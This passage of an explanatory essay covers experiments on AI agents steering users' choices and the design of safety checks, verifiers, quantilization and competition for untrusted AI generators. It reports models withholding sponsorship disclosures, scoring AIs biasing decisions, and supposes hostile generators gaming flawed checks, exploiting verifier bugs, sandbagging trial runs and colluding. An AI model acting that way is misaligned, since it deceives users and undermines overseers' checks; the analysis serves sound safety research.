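In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, it brought up the sponsored alternative more than 90 percent of the time. When GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsored flight, it did not disclose the sponsorship in 81 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the setting. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it also failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time. Like Grok under full checking, these models withheld facts, but Wu and colleagues detected no false statements by any of them about prices, durations or stops.

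The travel blog View from the Wing objected in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the test shows only that models follow instructions. It added that a richer customer may well prefer a more expensive airline. The results give the second point some support, since the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of well-off customers and 49 percent of poorer ones.

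The first point is largely right, but obedience does not explain everything. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini to act only in the customer's interest, they recommended the sponsored flight more than before, often over 90 percent of the time. The models also did not behave like agents trying to maximise the operator's revenue, which should favour the sponsor more when the commission rises from 1 to 20 percent. Most models took account of how much the price would hurt the customer, but they responded to the commission much less consistently. This may be partly because some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that they had little room to recommend it more.

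Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model per test. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. In another test, the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress. The open-weight models named a payday lender or its type of loan in 96 percent of replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search, so they may include some warnings against the loans. A hand check of 30 replies put the overcount below 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a rate of several percent.

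The replication also showed that scoring errors can easily change the result. In a first attempt, the model that graded the replies ran out of space to answer, and the measured sponsored rate was 4.7 percent, compared with about 65 percent implied by the original study. Another error let the grader read the assistant's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". As a result, the measured rate at which assistants hid the sponsorship was 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original.

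### What a comparison table fixes

Maier and colleagues also tried having the user ask for a neutral comparison table first, a remedy any user could apply. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent for the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero for the OpenAI models.

The request works like the opening example's rule that the agent must show all three candidates. It succeeded here, where the assistant had exactly two flights to show. An assistant that searches for flights itself could leave some out of the table, and the user would have no way of knowing.

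A complete table may not help either if the assistant has already skewed the choice through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this steering. Suppose a shopper cares most about a phone's battery and a little about its camera, and the sponsored phone has the better camera. The assistant asks only about cameras, and the shopper answers truthfully. A second system, which knows nothing about the sponsorship, then recommends the sponsored phone because it fits the answer best. An auditor who tested only the second system would find nothing wrong. The study uses simulated shoppers, so it can show how this steering works but not how much real shoppers lose.

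People may be easier to steer than AI agents. *The Illusion of Choice* tested assistants that drew on corrupted sources and were instructed to reframe the evidence. Their advice reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points and that of AI agents' decisions by up to 28. These maximum effects come from an artificial task with known right answers.

### Shopping agents with no sponsor to please

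Models also skew their choices when nobody asks them to. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) had three models buy everyday products from a mock shopping page. The prompt asked only for a good choice for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and recorded nearly 4,000 choices per model. The results date from October 2025, so newer models may differ.

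If all eight products were identical, a buyer with no position bias would choose the product in each place 12.5 percent of the time. The estimates imply the following choices in that case.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
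| Each place in the bottom row, on average | 6% | 7% | 10% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The position bias also remained when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, its bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

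Labels also affected the models' choices. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised the rate to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9 percent. Sellers can exploit such preferences. When Allouah and colleagues asked another model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of cases, by as much as 24 percentage points.

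A model can acquire habits like these even if they serve no goal. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows mathematically that a preference for certain positions or for popular items can arise from the way language models distribute attention, even if they learned correctly from past purchases. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models asked for advice in various fields repeatedly put AI at the top of their lists. This suits the companies that make the models, but the pattern alone does not show that anyone intended it.

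### Offering a menu or correcting the answer

An operator can restrict a model by listing the permitted options before it chooses, or by letting it choose freely and then altering its answer. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* compared these approaches in July 2026, using models that bid in an auction for a client. The client tells the model what the item is worth to her. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. If the item is worth 200 to the client, her best bid is 100, which gains her 33.3 on average.

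Suppose the operator clips high bids by keeping only 40 percent of any amount above 40. The bid of 100 then becomes 64, and the client's average gain drops to 29.0. She can undo this by claiming that the item is worth 380. The model then bids 190, the operator cuts the bid to 100, and her average gain returns to 33.3. All 25 models in the test left the client with a reason to exaggerate.

Five of the models also chose among bids of a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the stated value. In a third version, they bid freely after reading the clipping formula. The table shows how much a client lost on average by stating her true value.

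| Model | Answer clipped | Menu of bids | Told the clipping formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.8 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.8 | 0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

With the menu, four of the models picked half the stated value, so the client could state its true value. GPT-4o picked three quarters of the stated value, and did so in 14 of 15 further trials with the menu in random order. Knowing the formula helped only the two models that could work out which bid to submit.

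The menu is a permission set as in Holmström's model, where the agent knows the limits before it acts. But the comparison somewhat favours the menu, because it always included the client's best bid. In practice, an operator may not know which options to list. The two versions also allowed different bids. The experimenter imposed the clipping rule, so the test does not measure the safety limits that AI companies build into their models. GPT-4o's error shows that an agent can still choose badly from a permission set if it misjudges the options. The prompt told it to maximise the client's gain, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing anything else.

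### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause of the skew | What should change it |
|---|---|
| A goal | The size of the reward, or the risk of getting caught |
| An instruction | Removing the instruction or giving a different one |
| A bias | Position, labels or wording that should not matter |

The shopping experiment gives convincing evidence of position bias, because nobody gains when a model prefers a randomly assigned position on the page. The models' response to the "Overall Pick" label is harder to classify as bias, since a sensible shopper might treat the label as a sign of quality.

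The flight experiment chose sponsors at random, which rules out a preference for particular airlines. However, the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one, so a model that chose expensive flights to suit wealthy customers would also appear to favour the sponsor. The instruction probably explains much of the effect, because the shopping models, which had no such instruction, penalised sponsored products, though this comparison is across different models and tasks. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses a cleaner design with human shoppers. It secretly makes a random fifth of all products sponsored, so steering is measured by how far the sponsored share of choices exceeds 20 percent.

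The disclosure game comes closest to testing whether a model pursues a goal, since Grok lied less and withheld more when lying no longer benefited it. But the prompt supplied that goal, and none of these experiments shows a model steering a choice towards a goal of its own. They don't rule it out either, because a model that recognised the test could have behaved better than usual.

Training blurs the distinction further. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after its developer trained it towards chosen values. The trained model was much less willing to change its recommendation when circumstances changed, and it ranked the interests of different groups differently. A company that uses such a model inherits these priorities and may be unable to remove them with a prompt. The comparison shows that training caused the shift, but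 not whether the developer wanted it.

The experiments also share some gaps. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping advice uses questions written by researchers and sends them through developer interfaces, not the products that consumers use. In all the tests, someone other than the agent also supplied the facts or options. An AI research agent that runs many experiments and reports only the best one would raise the same problem as a drug company that hides trials, but these tests don't measure how often that happens.

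### Why the remedy depends on the cause

In the ten-draw example from the section on hidden searches, a threshold of 0.72 raises a user's average payoff from 0.50 to 0.83 if the agent's tastes are unrelated to hers.

If the agent is instead a model that always offers the first item on the page, it loses nothing when the user refuses. If it keeps offering the first item whatever the threshold, the threshold lowers the user's average payoff to 0.24. She would do better to drop the threshold, shuffle the page, ask five times and keep the best answer, which yields 0.80. Shuffling would not help with the agent that has its own preferences, because it would offer the same favourite every time.

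A biased model may still apply a threshold if the prompt states it. The newest models in the shopping tests almost always obeyed a stated budget, colour or brand. But such a rule works as an instruction rather than an incentive, so a harsher penalty for bad proposals would add nothing.

If the skew comes from an instruction, the operator is the party that stands to gain. Users can give a counter-instruction, such as the request for a table, but the operator controls the prompt that comes first. Legal rules therefore have to apply to the operator. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission already treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but hides that payment affects the order.

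Consulting several models resembles hiring rival advisers, but it removes a bias only if the models don't share it. If a user picked one of the three shopping models at random, the models' column preferences would nearly cancel out. Each column would get between 22 and 29 percent of purchases, but the top row would still get 70 percent.

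## Untrusted AI generators: choosing among plans that pass a safety check

A company can use plans from an AI it does not trust if it can check each plan before acting on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design for such checks. A world model predicts what a plan would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the plan meets the specification if the world model is right. Where no proof is possible, the verifier may instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of work under "guaranteed safety by design".

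One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably cannot make certain pathogens. Another is an AI that translates computer programs from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws.

The design does not depend on the AI's goals or on how its developers built it. Finding a plan that comes with a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check the proof. People then have to trust the checking code, the specification and the world model, but not the AI.

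In delegated search terms, the AI is an agent that generates candidates, and the plans that pass the check form a permission set. The principal usually learns little from a safety check about how useful a plan is, so it still has to choose among the plans that pass. The principal can set a threshold on usefulness, which guarantees half of the first best under the assumptions of Kleinberg and Kleinberg, or it can draw a plan at random.

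### Which assumptions an AI generator meets

| Assumption | Company or department as agent | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates are independent | Fails if a boom or slump moves all values together | Fails if the same weakness affects all of a model's plans |
| Principal knows the number of candidates | Rarely true | True of runs, but not of plans considered within a run |
| Principal knows the distribution | Needs experience of similar cases | Can sample the model, until the model changes |
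| Principal keeps to its rule | Needs a reputation or a legal duty | Software can apply the rule |
| Principal can check a candidate's value | Often true | True only of what the specification covers |

A principal can restart a model with no memory of its last answer, so one run doesn't influence the next. The plans may still all be poor because the model is bad at the task, which undermines the guarantee of one half as a recession does. But the principal can find out how good the model is by trying it on similar tasks first, and it has no such test for a recession.

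The principal also decides how many times to run the model. To work out how good a plan to hold out for, the principal needs to know how many plans the model considered in total, but it may not know how many the model dropped before giving each answer. Outsiders know even less. When OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that a model had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

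Readers can judge a model's proof without knowing how many attempts it took, because failed attempts don't affect whether the proof is correct. In drug trials, by contrast, hidden failures make a successful trial less convincing. The number of attempts does help readers judge how capable the model is.

A principal can learn about the distribution by collecting hundreds of plans from a model in a short time, and these can be enough to set a reasonable threshold. The principal has to collect new plans for each new version of the model. A model that recognises these trial runs might also hold back its best plans, as a forward-looking agent would.

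Committing to a threshold is easier here than in merger review, because software can reject every plan below it without anyone having to turn down a decent plan in person. This works only if the staff can't override the software.

Unlike a competition authority reviewing a merger, the principal can retrain the agent. But if training rewards plans that pass the check, the generator may become better at passing it without becoming safer. How much this matters depends on how much the check covers.

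### When more search does harm

In the ten-draw example from the section on hidden searches, values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a hostile agent proposed the worst candidate that met the threshold. If the check is perfect, the principal benefits when such an agent searches more, because the principal can then raise the threshold.

Now suppose one candidate in a hundred is harmful, causing the principal a loss of 1, but still passes the check and meets the threshold. A hostile generator will propose such a candidate whenever it has one. The chance that it finds at least one among n candidates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

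| Candidates | Payoff, perfect check | Chance of a harmful plan that passes | Payoff, flawed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 9.6% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 63% | −0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | over 99.99% | −1.00 |

With this flaw, the principal does best by limiting the generator to eight candidates, which yields an average payoff of 0.62. If a harmful plan caused a loss of 10 instead of 1, the principal should allow only one candidate.

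Keeping the chance of harm below 1 percent with 1,000 candidates requires that no more than about one candidate in 100,000 be both harmful and able to pass. A second check helps if it misses different harmful plans than the first, but running the first check again does not help. If the second check catches 99 percent of the harmful plans that the first misses, the chance of harm with 1,000 candidates falls to 9.5 percent, about the same as with ten candidates and one check.

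Picking a plan at random also helps, provided the principal picks from everything the generator found. If all 1,000 candidates pass and the principal picks one at random, it gets a harmful plan 1 percent of the time. If the generator instead chooses ten plans to submit, a random pick from those ten is harmful about 88 percent of the time, because the generator has ten harmful plans on average and will submit as many of them as it can.

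Errors in the world model cause the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe over n steps should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90 percent if ε is 0.1 percent and the plan has 100 steps. But a generator that looks for mistakes in the world model will pick plans that depend on them, so the model may be wrong far more often on the plan it proposes than on ordinary plans.

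This can happen even if the generator is not hostile. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an easily measured stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises against it. If some harmful plans look especially useful, a generator that optimises only for usefulness will find them. They propose making the specification very accurate and, where feasible, having the world model err on the side of caution. A cautious world model, like a stricter threshold, will also lead the verifier to reject some good plans.

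A hostile generator also has to identify harmful plans that will pass. If it can run its own copy of the verifier, it can test a thousand plans in private and submit one that passes, like a drug company that hides its failed trials. Suppose instead that it can't predict the result, one harmful plan in a hundred passes, and the principal shuts the generator down after its first failure. The first harmful plan it submits then has a 1 percent chance of passing, and if that plan fails, the generator can't submit another. Shutting generators down after one failure works only if honest generators rarely fail the check and the details of the check stay secret. Keeping them secret is difficult if outsiders are supposed to audit the check.

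### Drawing from a trusted source

A principal with a trusted source of plans can limit the damage without a perfect check. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which ranks the plans in a trusted distribution by how useful they look and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The distribution might be the plans a human expert would be likely to write.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives her main result. Choosing from the top 10 percent costs at most 10 times as much on average as using the trusted distribution directly, and choosing from the top 1 percent costs at most 100 times as much. To see why, let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution and c(a) its hidden cost, which cannot be negative. A draw from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each plan by at most 1/q, so

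average cost under the quantilizer ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (average cost under D)/q.

Suppose one expert plan in 10,000 would be disastrous. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent picks a disastrous plan at most 1 percent of the time, even if every disastrous plan ranks at the top. In that case, a principal who drew 100,000 expert plans and took the one that looked best would almost certainly get a disastrous one.

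Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better trade-off. For the bound to hold for every possible hidden cost, a method cannot make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was. The principal does best by giving the top plans as much probability as this limit allows and the rest none.

The bound assumes that any effects left out of the ranking can only be bad. The essay *when to use quantilization* compares this with two other cases. If hidden losses have a known limit, the principal may do better by taking the plan that looks best. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives any guarantee. For example, expert plans might do well on average because great successes make up for great failures, and a quantilizer could lose those successes while keeping the failures.

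The method also depends on who supplies the distribution. Suppose an untrusted generator writes the plans, makes one in ten disastrous and ensures that those look the most useful. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent will then pick a disaster every time. The bound still holds, but it limits the chance of disaster only to ten times one tenth, which is 1, so it rules nothing out. There is no bound for plans that the trusted distribution would never produce.

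A principal could train a second AI to imitate experts and sample plans from it, but would then have to trust the second AI to be accurate about rare events, which are the hardest to test. If the second AI produces a disastrous plan one time in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the bound for q = 1 percent is again useless.

Repeated choices also weaken the bound. After two separate draws with q = 10 percent, a particular pair of plans can become 100 times as likely, and after ten draws a particular sequence can become 10 billion times as likely. This matters when plans are harmless one at a time but dangerous in combination. If each plan causes harm separately, the total harm stays within ten times the trusted level.

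### Taking the list away from the agent

If control of the list gives an agent its steering power, the principal can have the list written without the agent. *Towards Selection as Power*, by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) of the bank Santander's AI lab, proposes such a system. A fixed procedure draws up a deliberately long list of options. The AI scores them and must give arguments for and against each, but it can't add or remove any. Another procedure then filters the options and chooses among the rest by weighted lottery. The system fixes the lottery's random numbers in advance and reveals them only after the AI finishes scoring.

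The tests covered 15 banking tasks, such as fraud detection, with five kinds of attack by the scoring AI. An attack succeeded if it biased what the decision-maker saw without triggering a block. The table averages results across the full system and versions with individual safeguards changed.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating differences between scores | 83% |
| Putting every score just above the cutoff | 75% |
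| Varying scores to exploit the lottery | 34% |
| Giving one-sided arguments | 30% |
| Trying to change the display order | 0% |

With all safeguards in place, 45 percent of attacks succeeded. The average was also 45 percent when the AI could see the random numbers in advance, so the test is little evidence that the secrecy of the lottery mattered. The test included few runs of each combination, and the options came from a small fixed pool.

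de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz did not test attacks that hide options, because their design makes hiding impossible. But the results suggest that much of the steering power moved from the list to the scores. This resembles the case that Goel and Hann-Caruthers studied, where the agent can't hide a candidate but can misdescribe it. A principal that takes the list away from the AI therefore still needs some way to check the scores.

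It also needs another source of good options. This is realistic for a pension menu, since anyone can look up the available funds, but much less so for a new drug or an unsolved mathematical problem, where the principal uses the AI because nobody else has found an answer. Even then, the principal can use an outside list as a fallback and accept the AI's own proposal only if it is verifiably better than anything on the list.

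### When other AIs count as rivals

The principal could instead ask several AIs and let them compete. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can work even if none of the AIs shares the principal's goals, as long as their biases offset one another.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Two drugs, A and B, are each right for half the patients, but the doctor can't tell which patient needs which. She gets 1 if a patient receives the right drug. Each AI also gets 1 in that case, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug, whichever AI she consulted. The developers first fix how the AIs will behave, and the doctor then chooses the AI that serves her best.

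| AI the doctor follows | Doctor's payoff | Payoff of the AI favouring A | Payoff of the AI favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that always recommends A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| One that always recommends B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| One that is honest | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If only the first AI existed, it would always recommend A. The second AI can win the doctor over by offering honest advice, which raises its own payoff from 0.5 to 2. The first AI can respond in the same way if the second starts to favour B. The only stable outcome is that the doctor gets honest advice.

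The general condition is that the user's payoff u is close to a weighted average of the AIs' payoffs Uᵢ, apart from a constant c:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε for every action and every state of the world.

In the example, each weight is one half and the biases cancel exactly, so ε is 0. Collina and colleagues prove that when the user compares all the AIs and then chooses one, in any equilibrium she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. If she got much less, the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs would also be lower than under aligned advice, so at least one AI would gain by offering aligned advice and being chosen.

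If both AIs are copies of the one that favours A, each gets 2.5 when the doctor always prescribes A and only 2 when the advice is honest, so neither has a reason to offer anything better. Adding more copies would make no difference, because the average of identical payoffs is the same payoff.

In *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, by contrast, agents with the same tastes still compete, because only the one whose proposal wins gains anything. So copies of one model compete if each wants its own proposal to win, but not if they all want the same outcome. A developer could reward each copy for winning, but the copies might still share a goal as well. Copies that share a goal may also act alike without communicating, so keeping them apart may not prevent collusion.

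Collina and colleagues tested whether different prompts can create enough variety. They ran GPT-4.1 mini with 100 reworded versions of a prompt and looked for the weighted combination of its answers that best matched a target. For moral judgements, the best combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single prompt. For film ratings, it had 71 to 75 percent less.

The moral test is weak evidence about copies because its target was the same model's answers to the original prompt. Any bias common to all the versions would have been in the target too. The film test compared the answers with ratings from real people, so a shared bias would have counted as an error. The weights mattered in the film test, since a simple average did worse than the best single version. Neither test involved AIs trying to steer anyone.

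They also simulated the competition with up to six AIs, using tables of payoffs instead of language models. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second AI usually improved the user's result substantially. Real users may do worse, because the theory assumes they can work out how each AI will behave and that the AIs reach an equilibrium. It also assumes that each AI's behaviour is fixed in advance, which may become less accurate as AIs start to remember earlier sessions.

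Competition among generators does not fix a flawed safety check. Suppose ten generators produce 100 plans each, one generator is hostile, and one plan in a hundred is harmful but passes the check. The hostile generator has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful plan that passes. If that plan also looks the most useful, it wins, however good the other nine generators' plans are.

### Computer-checked mathematics

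Mathematics is the most favourable case for an untrusted generator. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that users can also export proofs and check them independently.

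No world model is needed, because a theorem does not describe the physical world. The specification is the theorem's statement, which is often short enough for an expert to read. If the principal also chooses the problem, the generator can choose only which proof to give, so it has little influence left over the outcome.

The ten problems that OpenAI's model solved in the summer of 2026 show how far this can reduce the need for trust. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model found the arguments and then formalised each in Lean. One result extended a 2016 theorem by Henry Yuen. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct because it has a Lean formalisation, although he had not yet had time to digest it.

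In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that the company has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

The kernel itself can have flaws. In 2026, developers found a bug in Lean's kernel that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject invalid proofs. A generator that gains from passing the check has a reason to look for such bugs. Checking each proof with several independently written kernels makes exploiting a bug much harder, because the generator would have to find a flaw that they all share.

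Extra kernels do not help if the statement is wrong. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrates this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He wrote a version that looks right but replaces the equation with a subtraction whose result must be 0. Lean rounds negative results up to 0 when subtracting whole numbers, so 6 − 20 gives 0, and the pair 3 and 3 passes for 20 and every other even number from 6 up. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, although the pair was wrong for all but one of the 999,998 numbers he tested. The kernels had correctly checked a statement that was not Goldbach's conjecture.

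The danger is greater when an AI also translates the statement into Lean. Xena's post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's 722 papers. The statement is the part people most need to read themselves, and it is usually far shorter than the proof.

Even if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the written argument remains unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. If the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the theorem is still true, because one valid proof is enough. But the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods.

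In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that proofs are mainly for understanding. Mathematicians come to believe and use a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and their attention is limited. On this view, a company that releases 722 papers at once influences what mathematicians work on, even if every theorem is true. Checking the proofs in Lean doesn't prevent this, because Lean doesn't measure whether a result deserves anyone's time.

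Outside mathematics, the specification usually leaves out more of what matters, and mistakes can do more harm. A translated program can be shown to match the original and still have a kind of security flaw nobody listed. A DNA synthesiser that provably blocks every pathogen on its list would still make a new one that an AI designed.
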